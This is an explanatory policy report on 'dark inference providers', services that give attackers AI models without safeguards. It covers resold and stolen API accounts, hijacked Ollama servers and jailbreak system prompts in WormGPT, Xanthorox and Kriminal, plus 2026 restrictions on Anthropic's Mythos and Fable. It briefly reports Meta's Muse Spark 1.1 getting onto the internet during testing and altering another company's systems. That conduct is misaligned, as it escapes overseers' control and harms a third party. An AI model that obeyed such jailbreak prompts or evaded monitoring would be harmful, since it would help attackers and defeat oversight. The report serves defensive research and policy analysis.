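# Dark inference providers: how attackers run AI models outside the reach of lab safeguards, and what this means for policy

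## What a dark inference provider is

A dark inference provider is a person or company that lets others use an AI model without the safeguards, logging and identity checks that a responsible provider applies, and that either knows some of its customers are attackers or does not care whether they are. Some run the model themselves, while others resell access to a model that somebody else runs. The term has no settled definition, and researchers use other names for parts of the same trade, including "shadow APIs", "malicious LLM applications" and "dark LLMs" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

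Dark inference providers matter for policy because AI companies and governments try to keep dangerous abilities, especially hacking, away from attackers by controlling who may use the strongest models and for what. They depend on whoever runs the model to enforce those limits.

### Weights, inference and providers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains the mechanics for non-specialists. A user's text passes through the first layer, the result passes through the next, and so on until an answer comes out. Training sets the weights, and for a leading model it costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. It is far cheaper, though the most capable models still need specialised hardware.

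GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and alter its weights. It has 753 billion parameters and is a 1.51-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It fits on an ordinary hard drive, although running it takes much more hardware. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or authorises. Customers use it through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed.

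Somebody who lacks the hardware for a large open-weight model can still use it through an inference provider, an ordinary, lawful business that runs the model and charges for access. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the number of such providers had risen sharply and that open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. A responsible company that serves an open-weight model can filter, log and ban just as OpenAI can. "Dark" therefore describes whoever runs a model or sells access to it, not whether the model is open-weight.

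### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it. The customer's program sends the text over the API with a key, a secret string that ties the request to an account. The provider can refuse an account to anyone who fails an identity check or is in a country it does not serve, and it can cap how many requests each account sends.

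An input filter, often a separate and smaller AI model, may then check the text for forbidden requests before the main model processes it. The developer has usually trained the main model to decline certain requests, and this tendency to refuse is part of the model's weights. Another filter can check the answer before it reaches the user. The provider can also store the request, the answer and the account details, which lets its staff review suspicious use later and close the account.

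Filters, logs and bans are part of the hosted service, so they don't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it independently. Safeguards trained into the model, such as refusals, do come with the weights, but users can remove them with little loss of ability, as Rescorla notes. Uncensored versions of popular models already circulate widely.

Even on mainstream cloud services, customers may have to choose to log prompts and answers. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that intruders used other companies' Amazon cloud accounts to access AI models hosted by Amazon. None of the victims had turned on full logging, and the default logs left out prompts and answers, so the victims could not find out what the intruders had asked for. Researchers at the security firm Permiso then leaked a key of their own as bait, with logging turned on. Within minutes, someone was using it to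 run a sexual role-play chat service.

Even a provider that does everything right will miss some misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models. The hacker met very little resistance because such requests look much like lawful security testing. Safeguards on a hosted model raise the chance of a refusal and leave a record, but they do not guarantee that the model will refuse or that anyone will read the record in time.

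### Knowledge, indifference and the grey area

The closest precedent for defining a dark inference provider is the "bulletproof" web host, which rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints. Officials and security companies have long dealt with such hosts. NCSC New Zealand's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025) defines one as a host that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases their infrastructure to cybercriminals". This definition has some official weight because CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), the American original of the guidance, lists the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of five other countries as co-publishers. It is narrow because it requires intent. Arnold (2026), writing for the anti-abuse organisation Spamhaus, applies a looser standard to the firms that supply bulletproof hosts, saying that they enable crime "either deliberately or due to poor customer vetting and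 abuse prevention".

For inference, the looser standard of indifference is more useful than a test of intent. A reseller who takes anonymous payments and keeps no records can avoid ever learning what customers do, so a test of intent would not cover that reseller. But indifference has to mean more than failing to catch someone, or every large AI company would qualify. An operator is indifferent if it sets up its service to avoid finding out about abuse, or if it hears of abuse and carries on as before.

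A lack of refusals does not by itself make an inference provider dark. Under a verified access scheme, a lab gives vetted security professionals abilities that it blocks for everyone else. The model refuses these users less, but the lab knows who they are and can read the logs.

Services that advertise "uncensored" models are harder to classify. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, derive from one another, and identified 11,598 that lack proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. The count includes models with ordinary uses. The most downloaded, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its French developer released without moderation and that researchers and businesses build on. The same study found 52 web applications built on uncensored models,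 with uses including erotic role-play, storytelling, unrestricted chat, help with hacking and writing malicious code. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, which is a serious crime, but adult fiction is lawful in many countries. A single service can host both lawful and criminal uses, and whether its operator counts as a dark provider depends on what the operator does about the criminal ones.

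### Four ways around a responsible provider

An attacker who wants to avoid a responsible provider's controls has four broad options. They differ in whose computers run the model, and therefore in who could still step in.

The attacker can buy resold access to a lab's own model. The reseller holds accounts with the lab, or has stolen other people's, and passes customers' requests through them. The model still runs on computers that the lab or an authorised cloud company controls, with its refusals and filters in place. But the lab can't tell who is sending the requests, because its records show only one account, which any number of people may be using.

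Much of this trade has nothing to do with attacks. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to closed models, get around the labs' regional blocks and do not document where their supply comes from. They identified 17 of these services, 15 of them run by individuals whose identities were not transparent. They also found that 187 academic papers had used the services, most of them by authors in places such as China where the labs restrict access. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a similar network of vendors who sell American models cheaply to Chinese developers. Reselling breaks the labs' terms of service, but that alone does not make a reseller a dark inference provider. It becomes one when its customers include attackers and it knows or does not care.

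Buyers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of these endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from patterns in its answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, one Google model scored about 84 percent through Google's API and about 37 percent through the three resellers they audited. Fingerprints are probabilistic evidence, and the tests covered only those three resellers, but a service that presents itself as a reseller may be running a different model out of the lab's sight.

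Some dark providers hijack other people's servers and sell access to them. Many people and firms run open-weight models on their own computers with a program called Ollama, and some leave those computers open to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a survey of these exposed machines by the security company SentinelOne, found 32 percent of them at the largest cloud companies and another 32 percent on telecom and home networks. An exposed server has not necessarily been hijacked, and its owner is careless at worst. When a server is hijacked, no lab is involved, and the owner, the only person who could look at the requests, usually doesn't know they exist.

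Hidden hosting is the simplest form of the business. An operator runs an open-weight model on hardware that no responsible provider monitors, and sells attackers access through an API or a chat page. Customers need little skill and no hardware of their own. They also pay for the operator's promise not to refuse requests, record prompts or ban users, although the operator could do all three. They have to trust a criminal supplier with their prompts, which may name their targets.

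Finally, an attacker can run an open-weight model privately, without a provider, on a bought or rented machine. If the machine is rented, the cloud company knows who pays the bill but does not normally read the prompts. Uren argues that the person who hacked the 14 companies could have got the same automation from Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model that can run on local hardware. Private use falls outside the definition of a dark inference provider, but it is included with the other three because it limits what any rule for providers can achieve. Such a rule would not affect an attacker with the money and skill to run a model alone.

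These options overlap in practice. ReliaQuest, a security company that studied criminal forums, found discounted premium accounts on sale alongside subscriptions to "dark" models, while other users were moving to uncensored open-weight models.

### Where the idea comes from

Crude services of this kind appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Between February and September 2023, Lin, Liao and colleagues gathered 212 examples of malicious applications built on language models for *Malla* (2024). Some sent customers' requests to the labs' public APIs, adding wording designed to get past the safeguards. Others ran uncensored open models. Both resale and hidden hosting were therefore present from the start, though the models were weak by later standards.

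By 2025, some people who write about AI safety were making a broader prediction. They argued that because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, black markets would grow around models stripped of their safeguards and tuned for hacking or disinformation, as they had around malware and stolen data. This prediction mostly concerned the sale of models. But open models are free to download, while the hardware and skill needed to run a large one are scarce, and a dark inference provider sells those.

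Joshua Saxe made the prediction about providers in late June 2026, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe had founded the team at Meta that tests how well models can hack, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, and has since co-founded a security company. Attackers could already get into closed models with fake accounts and inventive prompts, but the provider kept records, and a later investigation could expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had held many of them back. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because it was the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out a long technical task on its own. Saxe therefore expected a "dark economy" to form around serving such models by API, made up of inference providers and suppliers of the software that lets a model use tools, like the existing criminal markets in malware and stolen passwords.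 The post describes dark inference providers but does not use that phrase.

A reader commenting on Saxe's post explains the business opportunity for dark providers better than the post does. The reader says that big models are still hard to deploy and that using an outside API provider is risky because of monitoring. A dark provider would solve both problems.

This is a forecast based on incentives, and the post identifies no such provider in operation. Its view of GLM-5.2's ability was also somewhat generous. Saxe cited reports that the model was as good as, or nearly as good as, Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but put its hacking ability level with that of the older Opus 4.6, from February (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Anyone who can run it still has a strong model. The claim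 about what attackers want is harder to check because, as Saxe later told ChinaTalk, nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI. The existence of the dark economy is therefore equally difficult to confirm or rule out.

### The problem for policy

Restrictions on a model's capabilities take effect at the provider. A lab can withhold a model, weaken it or open it only to vetted customers, and a government can press the lab to do so. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts two events from June 2026. Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking ability, was available through an API that the company or a regulator could switch off, and it was switched off that month. GLM-5.2 was released the same month as a file that anyone could download and keep.

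When a lab turns off a model, resellers can no longer sell access to it. Hijacked servers, hidden hosts and private machines are unaffected because they run open-weight models, and they are limited only by how good those models are. A restriction binds only those who use a provider that obeys it. These include hospitals and software companies that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. They also include attackers, as long as the unmonitored alternatives are so much weaker, more expensive or less reliable that attackers prefer to stay with such a provider.

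## What investigators have found

Most of what investigators know about dark inference providers comes from subscription chatbots, which sellers advertise on criminal forums and Telegram as AI without limits. The sellers usually claim to have built their own model, but investigators who examined the chatbots have more than once found that they ran on a model rented from a mainstream lab.

### Subscription chatbots

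WormGPT, the first of these services to become widely known, went on sale in mid-2023. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and that its creator claimed to have trained the model further on malware code and phishing templates. The creator soon shut the service down, blaming bad publicity.

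Sellers kept using the WormGPT name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later products sold under it on the criminal site BreachForums and examined by the security firm Cato Networks. One ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In each case the seller had written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every customer's message, that pushed the model to ignore its own rules. The two products would have looked much alike to a buyer. But xAI could in theory recognise the seller's instructions in its traffic and cancel the seller's keys, as Cato's Vitaly Simonovich told The Record, while anyone can host Mixtral without Mistral's help.

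The dark web has far fewer uncensored models than names for them. One security executive told The Record that it holds hundreds of such models. There may well be hundreds of names, but *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) gathered 212 malicious services and identified eight underlying models. The reason, according to Cato Networks (2025), is that adapting a free open model is far cheaper than training a new one.

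The best-established case of disguised resale is Xanthorox, which appeared on Telegram in October 2024 and on darknet forums in February 2025. Its developer said that it used custom models on dedicated servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The chatbot readily gave them its system prompt, much of which told the model to disregard every guideline and moral constraint. An operator who controls a model's weights has little need for such instructions, since anyone can download an uncensored model. When the researchers asked what the underlying model was, the chatbot repeatedly answered Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's computers.

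A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, because the operator can script it. But Trend Micro shared its findings with Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models. This means that at least some prompts from customers who had paid $300 a month for a private, self-hosted AI went to Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the service used several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

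Running on Google's computers probably made the product worse, too. Xanthorox wrote clean, well-commented malicious code on request, but its web access never worked, it knew nothing of fairly recent software flaws, and its operator threatened to ban anyone who used it to build phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues think the operator avoided features that Google might notice. This is a guess, although it fits the rest of the evidence. (Their article also mentions that Trend Micro sells a filter for catching such requests.)

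Kriminal, a service that investigators analyzed in 2026, advertises itself on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to break its rules. For ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, researchers at that security company read the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. The code named the operators' suppliers and linked to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. It listed xAI as the main source of answers, and the chatbot identified itself as xAI's model, Grok. The code listed OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many different models, as the source of some Llama and Mistral models. It also included Anthropic's Claude as an option for long documents, but didn't show how Kriminal obtained it.

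SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the link to Grok as confirmed by two independent methods and the link to Claude as supported only by the code. The caution about Claude is fair, but the Grok finding is slightly overstated because the code and the chatbot's answers both come from Kriminal's operators. They also differ on the version, since the code lists versions of Grok 3 and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. Still, both point to xAI as the supplier, and an operator who denies reselling has no clear motive to plant evidence of it. Confirmation from xAI would settle the question, as Google's did for Xanthorox. SiliconANGLE reported that xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts.

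ThreatDown argues that using several suppliers makes Kriminal resilient, because each one sees only its own part of the operation. That is true of the web host and the payment processor, but less true of xAI, which receives the prompts along with the operators' instructions to ignore all limits. xAI could cut off most of the service by closing a few accounts, though the operators could open new ones.

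Luciferus may be a genuine dark inference provider, running its own uncensored model. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos spotted the advertisement on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this, and judged with low confidence that the service uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sophos thinks such a service is more stable than a jailbreak, which stops working when the lab patches its model. Identifying the model as Qwen would not show whose computers it runs on, because a seller can run Qwen on a machine at home, on a rented cloud server or through a lawful inference provider that doesn't notice the misuse.

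Cato Networks places Nytheon AI in a similar group. The platform runs on Tor, the anonymity network, and offers a suite of uncensored models. Cato says sellers typically take free open models, remove the safeguards and add their own chat page.

It is unclear where some other services get their models. According to Unit 42, the developers of WormGPT 4, which went on sale in September 2025, will neither confirm nor deny that they simply jailbreak someone else's model. KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared in July 2025, is presented as custom-built, but its creator mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude" in a progress report. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes the tool of the same name as an uncensored dark-web tool identified in 2025. That label doesn't show whether the tool comes from a reseller or a hidden host, since both call their products uncensored.

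The table gives prices as the sellers advertised them.

| Service | First advertised or reported | Price per month | Model behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | Mid-2023 | Tens to hundreds of euros | GPT-J, open-weight | Creator's claims and later reports |
| "WormGPT" on Mixtral | October 2024 | Typically €60 to €100 | Mixtral, open-weight | Cato's analysis |
| "WormGPT" on Grok | February 2025 | Typically €60 to €100 | Grok, closed | Cato's analysis |
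| Xanthorox | October 2024 | $300 | Gemini and other commercial products | Google's confirmation |
| Nytheon AI | 2025 | Not known | Probably adapted open-weight models | Cato's description |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | Unclear | Creator claims a custom model |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 | Unclear | Developers won't say |
| Kriminal | 2026 | Free to $99 | Grok, with Llama and Mistral models; possibly Claude | Website code and the chatbot's answers |
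| Luciferus | August 2026 | $22 to $75 | Possibly Qwen, open-weight | Sophos, low confidence |

The number of people using these services is unknown, but the sellers' own figures are small. Kriminal's website claimed about 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages each. At the advertised price of ten cents a message, that comes to $1,840. KawaiiGPT claimed a little over 500 registered users, and WormGPT 4 had 571 subscribers on Telegram, some of whom were presumably researchers. Sellers have an incentive to inflate such figures, so these are minor businesses unless the serious customers are somewhere else.

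The tests of quality were also modest. Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer and received a working but rudimentary one. Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's machine and received an explanation in Russian followed by code, which it did not run. Such tests show that a service won't refuse, but not that it can find a new flaw or carry an intrusion through many steps without help. Those are the abilities that worry Saxe and that the labs are trying to restrict.

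### Resold and stolen accounts

The trade in resold AI access that isn't marketed to criminals is probably much larger. It ranges from theft to the resale of unused student discounts, and most customers seem to want cheap AI more than answers that safeguards would block.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a criminal group that the company calls Storm-2139. Members collected customers' login credentials that had leaked into public sources and used them to get into accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would produce, then resold the access with detailed instructions for generating forbidden content. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted and resold them, often at several levels of service and price. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. In February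 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States.

These are one side's allegations in a civil case, and Microsoft has an interest in showing that it enforces its rules. But it had better evidence than most investigators get, because the requests passed through its own service and a court order let it seize a website central to the operation. After the seizure, group members speculated about one another's identities in channels Microsoft was watching, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. That figure is unreliable because it came from someone trying to shift blame, but it gives some idea of the scale that people in the trade thought plausible.

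The customers mostly wanted sexual images, often of celebrities. The leaked cloud key in the 2024 Krebs on Security report was also used for sexual role-play. Both cases are good evidence that criminals can steal and resell access to closed models in an organised way, but they do little to show that hackers are the main buyers.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen API keys to sustain a campaign against multiple victims. Anthropic says this would have taken many skilled operators even a year earlier.

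Other attackers collect accounts for themselves. In a later 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two groups that it links to China. One tried to use a program that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts. The other, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines many accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay. Pooling accounts makes each one disposable and hides the pattern of one user's requests from any single lab. The case shows that the tools of the resale trade are good enough for state-linked spies, but not that these groups buy from dark providers, since they were acting as their own suppliers.

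Google's February report describes attackers who break into badly secured AI tools to steal the API keys stored in them, supplying what it calls a thriving black market. The keys' owners pay for the resulting use.

SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* describes the wider discount market. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and unauthorised resellers sell tokens for models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini at up to 90 percent below the official price. They collect free trials, resell educational and start-up quotas, exploit regional discounts and split single subscriptions among many users. Other sellers supply them with verified accounts, some of them obtained using harvested face videos and identity documents. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* adds that some accounts are obtained with stolen or fraudulent credit cards, while other tactics may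 be technically legal.

According to SOCRadar, resellers also make money by quietly substituting a cheaper model and by keeping customers' prompts and answers. It considers these logs the most valuable part of the business, because fraudsters can mine them for personal and financial details and developers can use them to train other models. The evidence is circumstantial. Collections of Claude's answers that appear to come from such logs have turned up on Hugging Face. An attacker who buys from such a reseller may therefore leave a record with it.

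SOCRadar is a security vendor that sells dark-web monitoring, and it appears to misstate at least one figure. It says resellers swap models in nearly half of all calls across 17 services. The figure appears to come from Zhang and colleagues, who found that nearly half of the endpoints they tested, rather than half of calls, failed the fingerprint check. To its credit, SOCRadar plays down the danger for most American and European organisations, calling it a matter of knowing their suppliers.

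The most careful measurement of any part of this trade dates from November 2026 and covers free access. AI companies offer limited free inference through their websites and apps, and some programmers write software that turns it into an API for other programs. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to count these projects in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*. They included a project if it drew free inference from a company's own website or app, offered a separate API, and relayed requests and answers between the two, in breach of the company's terms.

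The researchers started with 100 candidate projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Two of them examined 30 together to settle the criteria, then judged the other 70 separately and agreed on almost all of them. Of the 100 projects, 76 were genuine cases, and the team used their features to guide an automated search for more. In total, they found 513 projects drawing on 64 AI services. Just over half used at least one of four chat websites: DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. About a fifth of the routes the team traced could pick or rotate among several accounts, which lets a user with many free accounts get far more use than one account allows. Of the 62 services whose terms the team could examine, 58 explicitly forbade at least one of the practices involved.

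One of their examples is a project that used the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, to write code. Chipotle presumably never thought of its chatbot as something to guard. Any company that puts a capable model behind a public chat window may become an unwilling inference provider in this way.

The study found that 93 percent of the projects dated from 2026. The growth is probably real, but a search would miss projects that GitHub or their owners had already deleted, so the results may undercount projects from earlier years. Ten projects held 89 percent of all the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and the most popular had 75,841.

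Hou and colleagues counted code, so they could not measure how many requests pass through these projects or identify who sends them. They left out paid subscriptions, official developer APIs and locally hosted models, and did not study what people ask for. Most of the projects are best understood as a way to avoid paying. They matter here because an attacker can use the same software, and because a lab that sees a request arrive through its own chat page may not know that another service sent it.

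### Hijacked servers

SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet, made the largest count in this field. Over 293 days they found 175,108 different computers in 130 countries that exposed Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, to the public internet. About 30 percent were in China and 20 percent in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

That total is cumulative, and SentinelOne saw 36 percent of the machines only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 machines accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately identified about 10,600 exposed installations with high confidence. An attacker could therefore likely use thousands or low tens of thousands of machines on a given day.

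A scan of this kind can find exposed machines and list their installed models, but it cannot reveal other people's requests, so it cannot be used to count hijackings. The researchers came closest to measuring harm by reading system prompts, which were visible for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5 percent of those, or just under 2 percent of all the models observed, could enable harmful activity. The system prompts for the other three-quarters remain unknown. On at least 201 machines, the visible prompts included explicit instructions to drop safeguards, but the machine's owner most likely wrote them and may have wanted an uncensored chatbot for private use.

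Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were clearly using this spare capacity, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". The scan is evidence that the capacity exists, but the claim about criminal use needs other evidence.

Most of these machines would also be of limited use to a skilled hacker. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2, and were usually compressed to fit ordinary hardware. Models that small are adequate for spam and phishing emails, where volume matters, and the machine's owner pays for the electricity. The greater danger may be to the owners. Nearly half of the machines advertised tool-calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software, so a stranger who reaches the model may be able to reach whatever it is connected to.

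Better evidence of abuse comes from Pillar Security, an AI security company that set up honeypots, decoys that imitated exposed AI servers and recorded attacks on them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions against these decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel traced part of the activity to a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price.

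Cohen and Fogel describe a business with three stages. Automated scanners look for exposed AI systems. Computers linked to the marketplace then test these systems, typically two to eight hours later, to see which models respond and how well. Finally, the marketplace sells access, advertising on Discord and Telegram and taking payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. It rents its own servers from a bulletproof host in the Netherlands. Cohen and Fogel connect the marketplace to a person who uses the alias "Hecker", partly because the name appeared on the site's administration page, and say the marketplace was still operating when they published.

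A longer version by Cohen and Fogel shows that the 35,000 sessions came from several groups, so the total doesn't measure the size of this operation alone. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for ways into companies' internal systems and had no known connection to the marketplace. A honeypot also can't show how much access the marketplace sold, or whether its customers wanted to write ransomware or get cheaper help with homework. Pillar benefits if readers assume the worst, because it sells software that finds exposed AI systems.

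Some intruders install their own model instead of buying access to one. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that suspected China-linked hackers installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had broken into. Google suspects an espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. The model ran on the victims' computing power, and no outside AI company received the prompts. The case involves no dark provider because the hackers ran the model for their own private use.

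### How much of the supply depends on legitimate companies

Almost all the dark inference that investigators have documented runs on computers that belong to legitimate companies or individuals. Storm-2139, the discount token market and the repackaging of free inference all use models that labs and cloud companies serve. Bizarre Bazaar targets machines that belong to ordinary businesses and individuals. Of the nine chatbots in the table, three used closed models from mainstream labs, four probably used open-weight models, and the other two are unclear.

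The four that probably used open-weight models are the most likely to have used hidden hosting, though any that rent their hardware still depend on a cloud company. The evidence doesn't establish hidden hosting even for Luciferus, the most recent.

Investigators' methods are much better at finding resale than private hosting. Google could confirm that Xanthorox used Gemini because the requests passed through Google, but it would have had no such record of a private server running Qwen. ThreatDown found Kriminal's suppliers listed next to their billing pages, which an operator with its own hardware doesn't need. Labs see their own traffic, scans find open machines and researchers find public advertisements, so a careful host that sells to a few trusted customers and never advertises would escape every method described here. We therefore can't infer resale's share of the whole market from its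 high share among known cases.

Much of the evidence also predates GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Sancho and colleagues thought criminals kept returning to jailbroken commercial models because the models they could host themselves were not good enough. That reason weakens as open-weight models improve. Luciferus is the only chatbot in the table first advertised after GLM-5.2's release, and it appears to use an open-weight model. But WormGPT also used one in 2023, and one low-confidence identification is not enough to show that the trade is moving towards hidden hosting.

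## The case for restricting capability anyway

Most people who want to restrict dangerous AI models accept that some attackers will get around any restriction. They expect restrictions to mean that fewer attackers get the strongest models, and that those who do need more time and effort to get them.

A developer can withhold a model, decline to publish its weights, limit it to chosen partners, or sell a version with the dangerous abilities blocked. A government can forbid a developer to publish a model's weights, or order a company to cut off users of a hosted model. Companies and governments tried or seriously considered all of these restrictions in 2026.

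### Mythos and Project Glasswing

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it for general sale. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access through a programme meant to let defenders fix their systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June, Anthropic had invited about 150 more.

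On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that filter inputs and outputs to block most hacking work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made these classifiers overcautious, so they also block many harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a general release.

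The split has lasted: according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos is the same model as Fable 5.2 but is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. To offer Mythos, a reseller would need to steal or borrow one of a limited number of accounts, each belonging to a known organisation. Fable is much easier to resell, but resold access still goes through its filters.

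### The order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the two models came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

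The order was an unpublished Commerce Department letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could have access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests of other models, weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, so these results deserve some caution. David Sacks, the White House's former AI policy chief, said instead that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Krikorian,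 Mozilla's chief technology officer, noted in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that no public information showed which side was right.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fable stayed off (Fortune, 2026). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often.

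The shutdown is an awkward example for supporters of restriction, because the stated trigger looks minor and the order cut off the defenders along with everyone else. But it showed that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours and switched back on when it changes its mind. Krikorian, who called the shutdown reckless, still allowed that an export control "can buy friction and time, which is worth something". Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and no government could have withdrawn them after that.

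### Review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary for developers, and the executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

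The order doesn't mention open-weight models, but it defines a covered model by its hacking ability, so it could include a strong open-weight model as easily as a closed one. However, the working rules are in a separate framework, which the administration kept confidential. On 9 September, a coalition was still asking for the framework to be published (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

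The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got out onto the internet during testing and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the testing that 1.1 would need. The exemption also seems backwards because the review before release is officials' only chance to act on a problem in an open-weight model. If they miss a problem in a closed model, they can still act after its release, as they did with Fable.

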